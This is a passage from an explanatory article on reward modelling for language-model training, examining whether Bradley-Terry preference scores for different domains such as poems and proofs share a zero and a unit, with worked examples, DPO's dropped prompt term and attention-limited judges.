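# Can One Reward Score Compare a Poem with a Proof?

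## What does it mean to give a poem and a proof one score?

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a request, a scoring program turns the answer into a number (the *reward*), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers do this late in training, after the model has learned from a very large body of text, and they usually train on many kinds of task together. A single batch might hold a request for a sonnet, a geometry problem and a broken program to fix. Each answer gets one reward, and all the rewards feed into the same update of the model. It is far from obvious that a 0.7 on the sonnet means anything like a 0.7 on the geometry problem.

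### The training loop

A language model takes in text, called the *prompt*, and produces text, called the *response*. It gives every possible response some probability and draws one, which is why the same request for a poem yields a different poem each time. Researchers call the model the *policy* when they treat it as a rule that takes a prompt and returns probabilities over responses.

Where quality is a matter of judgement, the reward usually comes from a *reward model*. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second language model, with a small extra layer that outputs one number, then learns to predict their picks. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the standard formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If two responses have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability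 that a judge prefers the first is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the two scores as the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the number of times judges pick *i* for each time they pick *j*. If the scores are equal, judges pick each one equally often. Lambert fairly calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences, and nobody derived it from a theory of what makes writing good.

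When a program can test the response, developers use a *verifier* instead. It may compare the last line of a calculation with an answer key, or run code to see whether it does what the prompt asked. Most verifiers return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, though some give partial credit.

With either kind of scorer, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the scorer gives each one a reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward, often the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, to get the *advantage*. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. The slightly changed policy then writes new responses, and the process repeats.

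Run without restraint, this loop can spoil a model. A policy that learns too much from one reward gets worse at things outside the training prompts, a failure that Lambert discusses under the name of over-optimization. The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the *reference model*, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes the training step as maximizing reward minus this charge:

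$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference}).$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the policy, compute the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, and average the results. A response that the policy is ten times as likely to write as the reference contributes a term of about 2.3. If the two models give every response the same probability, the divergence is zero. Developers choose the coefficient $\beta$, which sets how much a given divergence reduces the reward. Training with verifiers uses the same loop, but developers usually handle the penalty differently.

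### One run, many kinds of task

A *domain* is a kind of task with its own standard of quality, such as poetry or mathematical proof. Developers have a practical reason to train a model on many domains at once, because training on only one can make it worse at others. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a training stage that runs 21 environments together, including maths, code, safety, chat and puzzles. An environment is a set of prompts with a way of scoring the responses. The report says that training in a single environment made the model much worse on other benchmarks. For the next version, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a stage that combines verifiers with reward models built on human preference, and scores each response with the scorer for its environment.

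Some developers keep the domains further apart. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes one stage on maths, code and visual reasoning, followed by another on general chat and open-ended tasks. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) names two common designs, which are mixed training and separate training runs followed by merging the models. Even the NVIDIA team, after its mixed stage, trains several specialists and distils them into one model. But mixing is common, and it puts rewards from very different sources in the same training run.

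The same reward can mean different things in different tasks. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports experiments on maths, question answering, code and creative writing. A maths response gets its reward for a correct answer, and a program's reward is the fraction of test cases it passes. For most of the creative writing, another language model compares the response with a reference text and awards 1 if the response is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if the reference is better. So a program scores 0.5 if it passes half its tests, while a story scores 0.5 if the model judges it about equal to its reference text. The same story may score 1 against a weaker reference text.

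Scores for different tasks need not have the same range. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the reward models for maths, logic and science learn a yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer matches the reference solution. Search tasks in the same system get a Bradley-Terry score, which has no upper or lower limit.

### What "quality" covers

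A machine can now often determine whether a proof is correct, which is one part of the proof's quality. The best-known tool for this is Lean, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, introduces as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows. Because the kernel is small, people who rely on the result have to trust very little code, and others can export the proof and check it independently. As an example of current practice, de Moura cites Alexeev and Mixon, who resolved a $1,000 prize problem of Paul Erdős and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof.

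A correct proof may still be unsatisfying to read. Johan Commelin led a team that used Lean to verify a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, who had admitted to some lingering doubts about it. The team found only minor corrections to make, and according to Lean (2026), it verified and simplified the argument without fully understanding it. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, would return the same result for a half-page argument that makes the theorem look inevitable and for forty pages of case-checking, because it doesn't measure the clarity and elegance that mathematicians prize.

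Many maths rewards are weaker than a Lean check. *ZGCM-1* (2026) gives a maths answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, so a lucky guess at the end of a broken argument earns full marks. A proof in ordinary prose may have no final answer to match, so developers rely on judgement. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training on 9,597 olympiad-style problems, chosen because the starting model solved them in one to three of four attempts. A language model judged whether those attempts succeeded, and another, GPT-5.5, marked the trained model's proofs on the 133 test problems. A proof's score can therefore come from a Lean check, a matching answer or a reader's opinion, and how it relates to a poem's score depends on which of these is used.

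No program can check a poem the way a proof kernel checks a proof. A program can count a sonnet's fourteen lines and test its rhymes, but a dreadful sonnet can pass those tests too. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) notes that in creative writing and other open-ended work, many different responses can be good answers to one prompt. It adds that quality has several dimensions, so a text may be creative but unfaithful to the request, or fluent but incomplete. A single score for a poem therefore combines different qualities even before it is compared with a proof's score. The general stage of *Ministral 3* combines them explicitly. A model judge checks each response against a list of criteria for the prompt, and the reward is the fraction met, so a response that meets any seven of ten criteria scores 0.7.

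### Two poems and two proofs

In an invented example, one prompt asks for a poem about the first snow of the year, and the policy writes two, A and B. Judges compare them 100 times and prefer A in 60. Another prompt asks for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and the policy writes C and D. Judges prefer C in 99 of 100 comparisons, but they never compare a poem with a proof.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these counts into score gaps by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are 60 to 40 for the poems, which gives a gap of about 0.41, and 99 to 1 for the proofs, which gives a gap of about 4.60. A reward model that fits the judges exactly could give B and D a score of 0, A a score of 0.41 and C a score of 4.60. Using these scores to rank C first, A a distant second, and B and D tied for last assumes several things that nobody has measured.

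### Ranks, zeros and units

Three claims are implicit in the league table. The first is that a poem and a proof can be ranked at all, so that C is better than A, worse, or exactly as good. The second is that the two sets of scores share a zero, so that a poem at 0 is just as good as a proof at 0. The third is that they share a unit, so that one more point is the same amount of improvement for a poem as for a proof.

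Two scales can differ in their zero, their unit, or both. Celsius and Kelvin have the same unit, but their zeros are 273.15 degrees apart. Inches and centimetres have the same zero but different units, and Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both. In each pair, a formula converts one scale into the other because both measure the same thing. No formula converts centimetres into degrees, because length and temperature are different quantities. We can't tell from the scores alone whether poem scores and proof scores measure the same thing, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, or different things, like centimetres and degrees.

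The psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the standard vocabulary for this in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information in them.

An *ordinal* scale records only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but any other rising sequence of numbers would work as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives a more familiar example. When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no particular reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7.

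On an *interval* scale, the steps are equal but the zero is a convention. We can multiply every number by a positive constant and add another constant, as we do when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. This keeps equal differences equal but can change ratios. For example, 60°C and 30°C convert to 140°F and 86°F, so the first number is no longer twice the second.

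A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary. A two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick whether you measure them in feet or inches.

The distinction between ordinal and interval scales matters because training maximizes average reward. Stevens argued that a mean makes sense only for interval scales and above. He held that averages of ordinal numbers are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, though he conceded that psychologists routinely took such averages and often got useful results. Maximizing average reward therefore treats the steps between rewards as equal, whether or not the judge who assigned them meant them to be.

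With two domains, someone can also rescale one and leave the other alone. An *offset* is a constant added to every score in a domain. With the proof scores unchanged, an offset of 10 for the poems would put B at 10 and A at 10.41. Changing the poems' unit instead, by multiplying every poem score by 20, would leave B at 0 and move A to about 8.1, again with no change to the proof scores.

| Statement | After adding 10 to the poems | After multiplying the poems by 20 |
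|---|---|---|
| A scores higher than B | still true | still true |
| B and D have the same score | false | still true |
| C leads D by more than A leads B | still true | false |
| C scores higher than A | false | false |

Comparisons within one domain still hold when that domain's unit and zero change. Comparing the size of a gain in one domain with a gain in the other requires only that the domains share a unit. Comparing a poem's score directly with a proof's score, as the league table encourages readers to do, also requires a shared zero.

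Ranking, however, does not require scores. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) distinguishes two terms that many writers conflate. Two kinds of value are *commensurable* if a common unit can measure both. Two items are *comparable* if they stand in some positive relation of value, traditionally that one is better than the other or that they are equally good. The idea of incommensurability began with the Pythagoreans, who found that no whole-number ratio relates the side of a square to its diagonal, even though the diagonal is longer. Chang points out that values can also lack a common unit while one item still ranks above another, as in a list of priorities. (Usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for items when neither is better and they are not equally good.) So a reader could be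 sure that C is a better piece of work than A without knowing how to convert points for a proof into points for a poem.

Such a reader would also have to say in what respect one item is better. The encyclopedia entry treats a comparison as involving two items and the consideration on which someone compares them. Someone could compare a poem and a proof on how well each does what its prompt asked, or on how much a reader would miss it, and C might win on the first and lose on the second. Philosophers dispute whether there is always an answer once the respect is settled. Some respects do not apply to both items. The entry's example is that nobody can compare the number four and the colour blue for tastiness. Logical validity similarly seems not to apply to a poem about snow.

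## Do preference comparisons say whether a poem beats a proof?

Ranking poems and proofs together requires a shared zero for their scores. In nearly all preference datasets, judges choose between two responses to the same prompt. Those choices don't constrain the overall level of each prompt's scores at all, so they can't establish a shared zero, even when a single reward model scores both poems and proofs.

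### What the likelihood leaves open

To train a reward model, developers search for the scores that make the judges' recorded choices most probable. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the function in the Bradley-Terry formula. If judges made $n$ choices, and in choice $i$ they preferred $y_i^+$ to $y_i^-$, then the logarithm of the probability of all their choices, the *log-likelihood*, is

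$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big).$$

Now add to every reward some function $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Each term of the sum contains only a difference, and

$$[r(x,y^+) + f(x)] - [r(x,y^-) + f(x)] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

So the log-likelihood does not change. Lambert makes this point for one constant added to every score. The version with $f(x)$ is stronger, because $f$ can add 10 to the score of every response to the snow prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every response to the prime-number prompt. Zhao (2026) proves this version in a few lines in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, and concludes that a reward model's zero level "is arbitrary for each prompt".

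In the invented example, judges preferred poem A to poem B in 60 of 100 comparisons and proof C to proof D in 99 of 100. Here are two sets of scores that fit those counts perfectly.

| | Poems near 0 | Poems near 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B, C, D | 0.41, 0, 4.60, 0 | 10.41, 10, 4.60, 0 |
| Judges prefer A to B | 60% | 60% |
| Judges prefer C to D | 99% | 99% |
| Judges prefer A to C | 1.5% | 99.7% |
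| Judges prefer B to D | 50% | 99.995% |

Both columns have a log-likelihood of −72.9. They give the same probabilities for the comparisons the judges made, but their probabilities that the better poem beats the better proof differ about as much as possible. Ten thousand more comparisons of A with B and of C with D would make the 60% and 99% estimates more precise, but wouldn't help us choose between the columns.

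Knowing how strongly the judges felt would not help either. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of a preference from clues such as the time a judge takes, since quick choices tend to be firm. But strength is still a gap between two scores, so $f(x)$ cancels as before if both responses answer the same prompt. The paper states that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, "cross-domain utility comparison is not grounded".

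### Connected comparisons

The *comparison graph* shows which scores the comparisons link. It has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that a judge has compared. The graph is *connected* if you can get from any point to any other along the lines. Otherwise, it consists of separate pieces called *components*. The example has two components, one joining A to B and the other joining C to D.

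Each line fixes the difference between two scores. If you choose a score for A, the line to B gives you B's score, and a line from B to a third poem would give you that poem's score. No line leads to C, so you can't work out its score this way. The scores therefore have one free constant for each connected piece of the graph.

Statisticians remove the single constant by convention, either setting one item's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states that one such condition is enough to make the scores unique when the graph is connected. The choice of convention doesn't affect the gaps between scores, since it moves every score by the same amount. When the graph has two components, one condition leaves the gap between them undetermined. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency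 of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that "no amount of data" of the same kind will settle the ranking of items in different components.

Real preference data are more fragmented than the example suggests because they split by prompt rather than by domain. If judges only compare responses to the same prompt, a poem about snow and a poem about the sea are as unconnected as a poem and a proof. A dataset with 10,000 prompts would have at least 10,000 components, and joining them all would take at least 9,999 comparisons between responses to different prompts.

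### When the estimates are finite

Connectedness determines whether we could work out the scores if we knew the exact probability that judges prefer one response to the other in each compared pair. In practice we have only a finite record of wins and losses. This creates a separate problem, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo encountered when he introduced the model in 1929.

Suppose D had lost all 100 comparisons with C. The line between them would still be there, but no finite gap between their scores would fit best, because a larger gap always makes the record more probable. A gap of 5 fits better than a gap of 4.6, and a gap of 10 fits better still. Zermelo, and later Lester Ford in 1957, found the condition that rules this out. A finite best-fitting set of scores exists, and is unique up to the one constant, if and only if, for every split of the items into two non-empty groups, each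 group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other.

Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, state the condition by replacing the graph's lines with arrows from winners to losers. The condition holds if the graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that you can follow the arrows from any item to any other. This is stricter than being connected, and in the example the proofs meet it only because of D's single win.

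The two kinds of failure affect predictions differently, as Butler and Whelan (2000) show for sports teams in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. If a chain of wins leads from one team to another but no chain leads back, the best-fitting probability that the first team wins is 1. That estimate is overconfident, but it reflects some results. If no chain leads either way, as with A and C in the original example, the probability is "arbitrary", and every value from 0 to 1 fits equally well.

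### Adding a bridge

The remedy is to ask judges the missing question. Suppose they compare poem A with proof C 100 times, on which is the better response to its own prompt, and prefer A in 30. The odds are 30 to 70, and their natural logarithm is −0.85, so A belongs 0.85 below C. With D at 0, the scores are now

$$C = 4.60, \qquad A = 4.60 - 0.85 = 3.75, \qquad B = 3.75 - 0.41 = 3.34.$$

One bridge also places B relative to the two proofs, although nobody compared B with either. It rules out the scores in both columns of the table. The new scores predict that judges would prefer the weaker poem to the weaker proof in about 97 of 100 comparisons.

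That prediction deserves some suspicion. The comparisons form a chain, B to A to C to D, and scores can fit any results along a chain exactly, so the data so far could not have shown that the judges weren't using a single scale. Comparing B directly with D could provide that evidence. If judges preferred B to D in only 60 of 100 comparisons, no set of four scores would reproduce all the results. The mismatch might come from chance, from the Bradley-Terry formula, or from the assumption that poems and proofs have a common measure.

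A bridge made of only a few comparisons leaves the offset vague. Wu and colleagues give the general formula for the uncertainty of Bradley-Terry scores, and for a single bridge it reduces to something simple. The standard error of the gap between A and C, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of bridging comparisons and $p$ is the proportion that A wins. With 30 wins in 100 it is 0.22, and the usual 95% range runs from judges preferring A 22% of the time to 40%. With 3 wins in 10 the standard error is 0.69 and the range runs from 10% to 62%, so we could not even tell which of the two judges prefer. (The approximation is rough for so few comparisons.) With a single comparison, one of the two has won every time, the arrows run only one way across the bridge, and the best-fitting offset is infinite.

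The factor $p(1-p)$ also matters for the choice of bridge. It is largest when the two responses are evenly matched. If one of them wins 99% of the time, judges need about 25 times as many comparisons to measure the gap equally well. Bong and Rinaldo include the same effect in their general analysis, where each line in the graph counts for less as the gap across it widens. Comparing a superb poem with a hopeless proof is therefore easy for judges but makes a poor bridge. The same factor affects the score of 3.75, which we measured from D. The gap between C and D depends on D's one win and has a standard error of about 1, so we know A's position relative to C much better than relative to D.

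Some researchers collect comparisons across prompts, but most reward models are trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. These models still assign every poem and every proof a numerical score.

### A penalty that picks the offset

A typical dataset fails both conditions. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports that most prompts in its training data have only one distinct pair of responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the usual situation as $N$ responses and $N/2$ comparisons, with each response compared once. If we fitted a separate score to each response, every winner's score would grow without limit, and the comparisons would not fix the scores for one prompt relative to those for another. So something other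 than the judges' choices must keep the scores finite and set their common level.

One standard fix is to subtract a small penalty from the log-likelihood, proportional to the sum of the squared scores. Fang and colleagues note that this guarantees a unique, finite solution whatever the comparison results. Bayesian statisticians get the same effect by assuming in advance that scores cluster around zero.

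The penalty also chooses the offset. Sliding all of a component's scores up or down together leaves the likelihood alone, so the penalty is the only thing with any influence over their level, and a sum of squares is smallest when the average is zero. This is true however small the penalty is. In the example without the bridge, a tiny penalty gives

$$A = 0.20, \quad B = -0.20, \quad C = 2.30, \quad D = -2.30.$$

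These four scores look like measurements on one scale. They imply that judges would prefer A to C 11% of the time, but the judges in the bridged example did so 30% of the time. The two poems also have the same average score as the two proofs, although nobody decided that they were equally good on average.

Adding more responses makes the problem worse. Suppose judges also see two dreadful poems about snow, each of which loses to B in 99 of 100 comparisons. The snow poems' average score falls, and the penalty pulls it back up to zero, which raises A from 0.20 to 2.60. A now scores higher than C, which is still at 2.30, even though poem A has not changed and nobody has compared it with a proof.

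*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions that earlier systems explicitly normalized rewards to average zero for every prompt, to reduce their variance. That may be a sensible engineering choice, but it assumes that average poems and average proofs deserve the same score. Wu and colleagues are more cautious and suggest analysing groups separately when no comparison links them.

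### Extrapolation by a neural network

A reward model computes every score from the response's text using the same learned parameters, so a comparison of two poems can change the score of a proof. Kaufmann and colleagues explain why sharing parameters helps within a domain. If judges prefer $a$ to $b$, and $c$ closely resembles $b$, a smooth function will tend to score $a$ above $c$ too. Sun and colleagues compare scoring a response that has not been judged to predicting a sports team's strength from its line-up before its first game.

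Shared parameters can also produce an offset between domains. Suppose a toy reward model gives each response 0.01 points per word, plus $w$ points if the response is a poem. Both responses to the snow prompt are poems, so $w$ cancels from every comparison and the judges' choices never affect it. It keeps its initial value unless a penalty on the parameters changes it. But judges do choose between longer and shorter responses to the same prompt, so the model can learn the 0.01 from their choices. It then gives a 400-word proof 3.4 points more than a 60-word poem for length alone, even though the judges only preferred longer answers to the same prompt and never compared a proof with a poem.

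Real reward models use far more information than length, and their extrapolations may be reasonable. A network might learn that judges mark down both poems and proofs that ignore the request, and its scores might then track how well each response does what its prompt asked. A poem and a proof can be compared in that respect. But we would need bridging comparisons to find out whether the scores do this, because the usual tests cannot detect an error in the offset.

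In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state the usual guarantee for pairs that can occur in the data. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the best possible fit recovers the judges' preferences for those pairs. For a finite dataset, they bound the error using a measure of connectivity, which is a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is when each item has one score. They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback, using another reward model's preferences as the correct answers. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback itself and 74.0% after training on HH-RLHF, which leans towards safety questions.

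Extrapolation therefore lowers accuracy even when the two responses share a prompt. Accuracy here means how often the right one of two responses to the same prompt gets the higher score, so adding 10 to every poem's score would not change any of these percentages.

### A theorem with one constant

Sun and colleagues appear more optimistic. They say that, with enough comparisons, the reward model's estimate "converges to the real reward value up to an additive constant". If that constant is the same for every prompt, poems and proofs are scored from the same zero, so their scores can be compared.

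Sun and colleagues represent each prompt and response together as an *embedding*, a list of numbers. They assume that every prompt and response has a true reward, which is a well-behaved function of the embedding. They prove that a suitable neural network, trained closely enough to its best fit, predicts the judges' choices with an error that shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. When they convert the predicted probabilities into scores, the estimated gap between two responses approaches the true gap over a large part of the embedding space. The conversion involves dividing by $p(1-p)$, which is small for lopsided pairs, so the guarantee weakens for them, as it did with the bridge.

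The answer depends on which pairs of responses the theorem covers. Sun and colleagues define each dataset entry as one prompt with two responses to it, but later note that the formalism doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt. These are different datasets, and the claim about a single constant is justified for only one of them.

Suppose we add 10 to the true reward wherever the embedding indicates a poem, with a smooth transition in the empty region between poems and proofs. The altered reward predicts every choice in the same-prompt dataset as well as the true reward does, so its prediction error is zero, but it is wrong by 10 on A against C. A bound on the average error over same-prompt pairs therefore cannot rule it out. The network recovers the true reward plus some function of the prompt from such data.

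If judges compare responses across prompts widely enough to link all the regions of the embedding space, the altered reward makes wrong predictions and the single constant is legitimate. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons, and their theorem is a good reason to collect them. But the theorem doesn't justify assuming that a reward model trained without them has a common zero.

### The term that direct preference optimization drops

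The free function $f(x)$ has a practical use in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference data without building a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the usual objective of average reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. The policy that maximizes it has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

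Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model. High-reward responses become more probable than they were under the reference, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

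Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every response the model could write. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula for two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore drops it and fits the policy to the judges' choices using only the first term, the *implicit reward*.

To justify this, Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the KL penalty. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one that has the implicit form, namely the one for which $Z(x) = 1$ at every prompt. The method therefore chooses an offset for each prompt, but it doesn't use comparisons between poems and proofs to do so.

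To see the effect of that choice in the example, suppose A and B are the only possible poems, C and D are the only possible proofs, the reference model is equally likely to write either response to each prompt, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy writes A 60% of the time and C 99% of the time. The implicit reward of A is $\log(0.60/0.50) = 0.18$, and that of C is $\log(0.99/0.50) = 0.68$. These rewards are the same whether we start with the scores with poems near 0, the scores with poems near 10, or the bridged scores, because $\beta \log Z(x)$ absorbs any offset.

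Standard DPO could not use a judge's comparison of A with C, because the two responses answer different prompts. DPO leaves out $Z(x)$, which cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Here the two prompts have different values of $Z(x)$, so they don't cancel and the term is needed. Without it, an implicit reward of zero means only that training left a response exactly as probable as it was under the reference model, which can be true of both a dull poem and a brilliant proof.

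## Is one point on a poem worth one point on a proof?

If judges have compared enough poems with proofs to connect the whole comparison graph, the offset between the two domains is no longer arbitrary. Proof C still leads proof D by 4.60 points, and poem A still leads poem B by 0.41, so the gap between the proofs looks about 11 times as large as the gap between the poems. Whether it really is that much larger depends on what a point measures.

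### A point is a degree of agreement

In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of one point means that judges prefer the higher-scoring response about 2.7 times as often as the other, or in 73% of comparisons. A lead of two points means 88%, and three points means 95%. The gap between two scores measures only how consistently judges pick the same winner, not how much better the winner is.

Suppose D is the same proof as C with a misprint that any reader would correct without pausing. Nearly every judge prefers C, because nobody has a reason to prefer D. Suppose also that the person who asked for the snow poem wants to read it at her father's funeral, and that A would serve her far better than B. The judges don't know about the funeral and split 60 to 40 in favor of A. Fixing the misprint then raises the score 11 times as much as replacing B with A.

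This is harmless as long as we only want the best response to one prompt. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model only needs to put the responses in the right order for that. The unit matters when we compare a gain on poems with a gain on proofs.

### Two unknowns and one number

Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between two responses, by whatever standard we want the reward to capture. Suppose judges perceive each response's quality with some error, and let $q$ be the typical size of the errors. If the errors follow the distribution behind the Bradley-Terry formula, then

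$$\text{log-odds} = \frac{\Delta}{q} = \beta\,\Delta, \qquad \text{where } \beta = \frac{1}{q}.$$

A high $\beta$ means judges see differences clearly. The standard model sets $\beta$ to 1 everywhere. Sun and colleagues state this assumption in their derivation, where the errors have the same spread for every prompt and response. Khorasani and colleagues let the spread vary by prompt instead. They note that multiplying a prompt's rewards and its spread by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

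Here are two explanations of the invented counts.

| | Equally clear judgement | Clearer judgement of proofs |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ for poems | 1 | 0.1 |
| $\beta$ for proofs | 1 | 2.3 |
| True gap between A and B | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| True gap between C and D | 4.60 | 2.0 |
| Judges prefer A to B | 60% | 60% |
| Judges prefer C to D | 99% | 99% |

In the last column, the poem gap is twice the proof gap. More comparisons of the same kind would determine the two products precisely, but not their factors.

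### When no single score fits

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds a theory of preference data around this product. It draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as far as it repays the effort. A judge with little time checks fluency, length and format, which are cheap to check, and may skip a logical step that takes work. Xing writes the log-odds of a comparison as

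$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the attention the comparison receives. The *default* $\eta$ is a pull towards one response for reasons such as its position or familiar format. Xing presents the equation as a simplified model that the economic theory motivates but does not strictly imply.

Under this model, a single set of scores may not exist. Xing proves that scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds around every loop in the comparison graph add up to zero. In the bridged example, judges preferred A to C in 30 of 100 comparisons. Now suppose they also compare B with C and prefer B in only 5 of 100. Going from A to B, from B to C and back to A gives

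$$0.41 - 2.94 + 0.85 = -1.68,$$

so no scores fit. Side by side, the two poems seem 0.41 points apart. Measured against the same proof, they seem 2.1 points apart. Judges may have paid more attention in one kind of comparison than in the other, and the counts don't tell us which figure to trust.

If every comparison gets the same attention and there are no defaults, all loops balance, and the fitted scores are the true rewards times a constant. But if all poem comparisons get the same low attention and all proof comparisons get the same high attention, loops made only of poems or only of proofs still balance. Checking loops within each domain can therefore miss a difference in units between the domains, which only loops containing both poems and proofs could reveal.

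Developers fit a Bradley-Terry model whether or not the loops balance, and Xing gives a small case where this goes wrong. Three responses, gold, silver and bronze, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer gold to silver 60% of the time, gold to bronze 60% of the time, and silver to bronze 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but if judges compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.11 for silver, 0.98 for gold and 0 for bronze. Silver scores higher than gold because it beat bronze by a much wider margin than gold did. In Xing's model, the margins differ because attention was ten times as high for silver against bronze as for gold against bronze.

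A better estimator would not solve the problem. Xing shows that for any rewards and any amounts of attention, some set of defaults makes them fit the data perfectly. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any rewards that rank the majority's choice higher in each compared pair will still fit, given suitable attention. The true gap between C and D could therefore be 0.01 or 100.

Low attention also increases the number of comparisons needed to answer the simpler question of which response is better. By Xing's lower bound, ordering A and B with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 20 comparisons, while one comparison is enough for C and D. When the product $\beta\Delta$ is small, halving the attention roughly quadruples the number needed.

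### Votes and rotated bars

Xing looked for unbalanced loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Chance alone unbalances some loops, so Xing also simulated 2,000 datasets in which each model had a single score. The part of the log-odds that no scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total (in squared terms) for the real votes, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations. A share of 4.2% or more would occur by chance with probability 0.008.

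So a single score per model is slightly wrong here. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and some of that loss is noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to a probability of 0.06. Xing acknowledges that pooling many prompts and voters could unbalance the loops without any difference in attention. Because the items are whole models, the votes can't be used to estimate $\beta$ for poems or for proofs.

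Xing's other test measures $\beta$ directly, using an earlier experiment with a much simpler task. In that experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they controlled the true gap. For a gap of one step, the log-odds of a correct choice were 0.45 (61% correct) for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 (94% correct) for the most sensitive. Bradley-Terry models fitted separately to these two people would give gaps that differ sixfold for the same two bars.

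In Xing's data, a single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Recording response times could therefore help to separate near-ties from missed differences within one domain. This would be harder between domains because a proof usually takes longer to read than a short poem, so the times would themselves have to be converted to a common scale. The bar task also has a correct answer, and the sixfold range is between people rather than between kinds of task.

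All this assumes that a trained reward model reproduces the judges' log-odds, which it may not. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Distance Distracts* that Bradley-Terry training makes larger updates for pairs whose internal representations are further apart, even when the model's prediction is equally wrong. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the reasoning pairs were closest together and got the weakest updates. A correct proof and a copy with one false step might therefore finish training with a smaller reward gap than 99% agreement implies. This would work against the larger gap that clearer judgement of proofs would produce.

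### Why judges disagree

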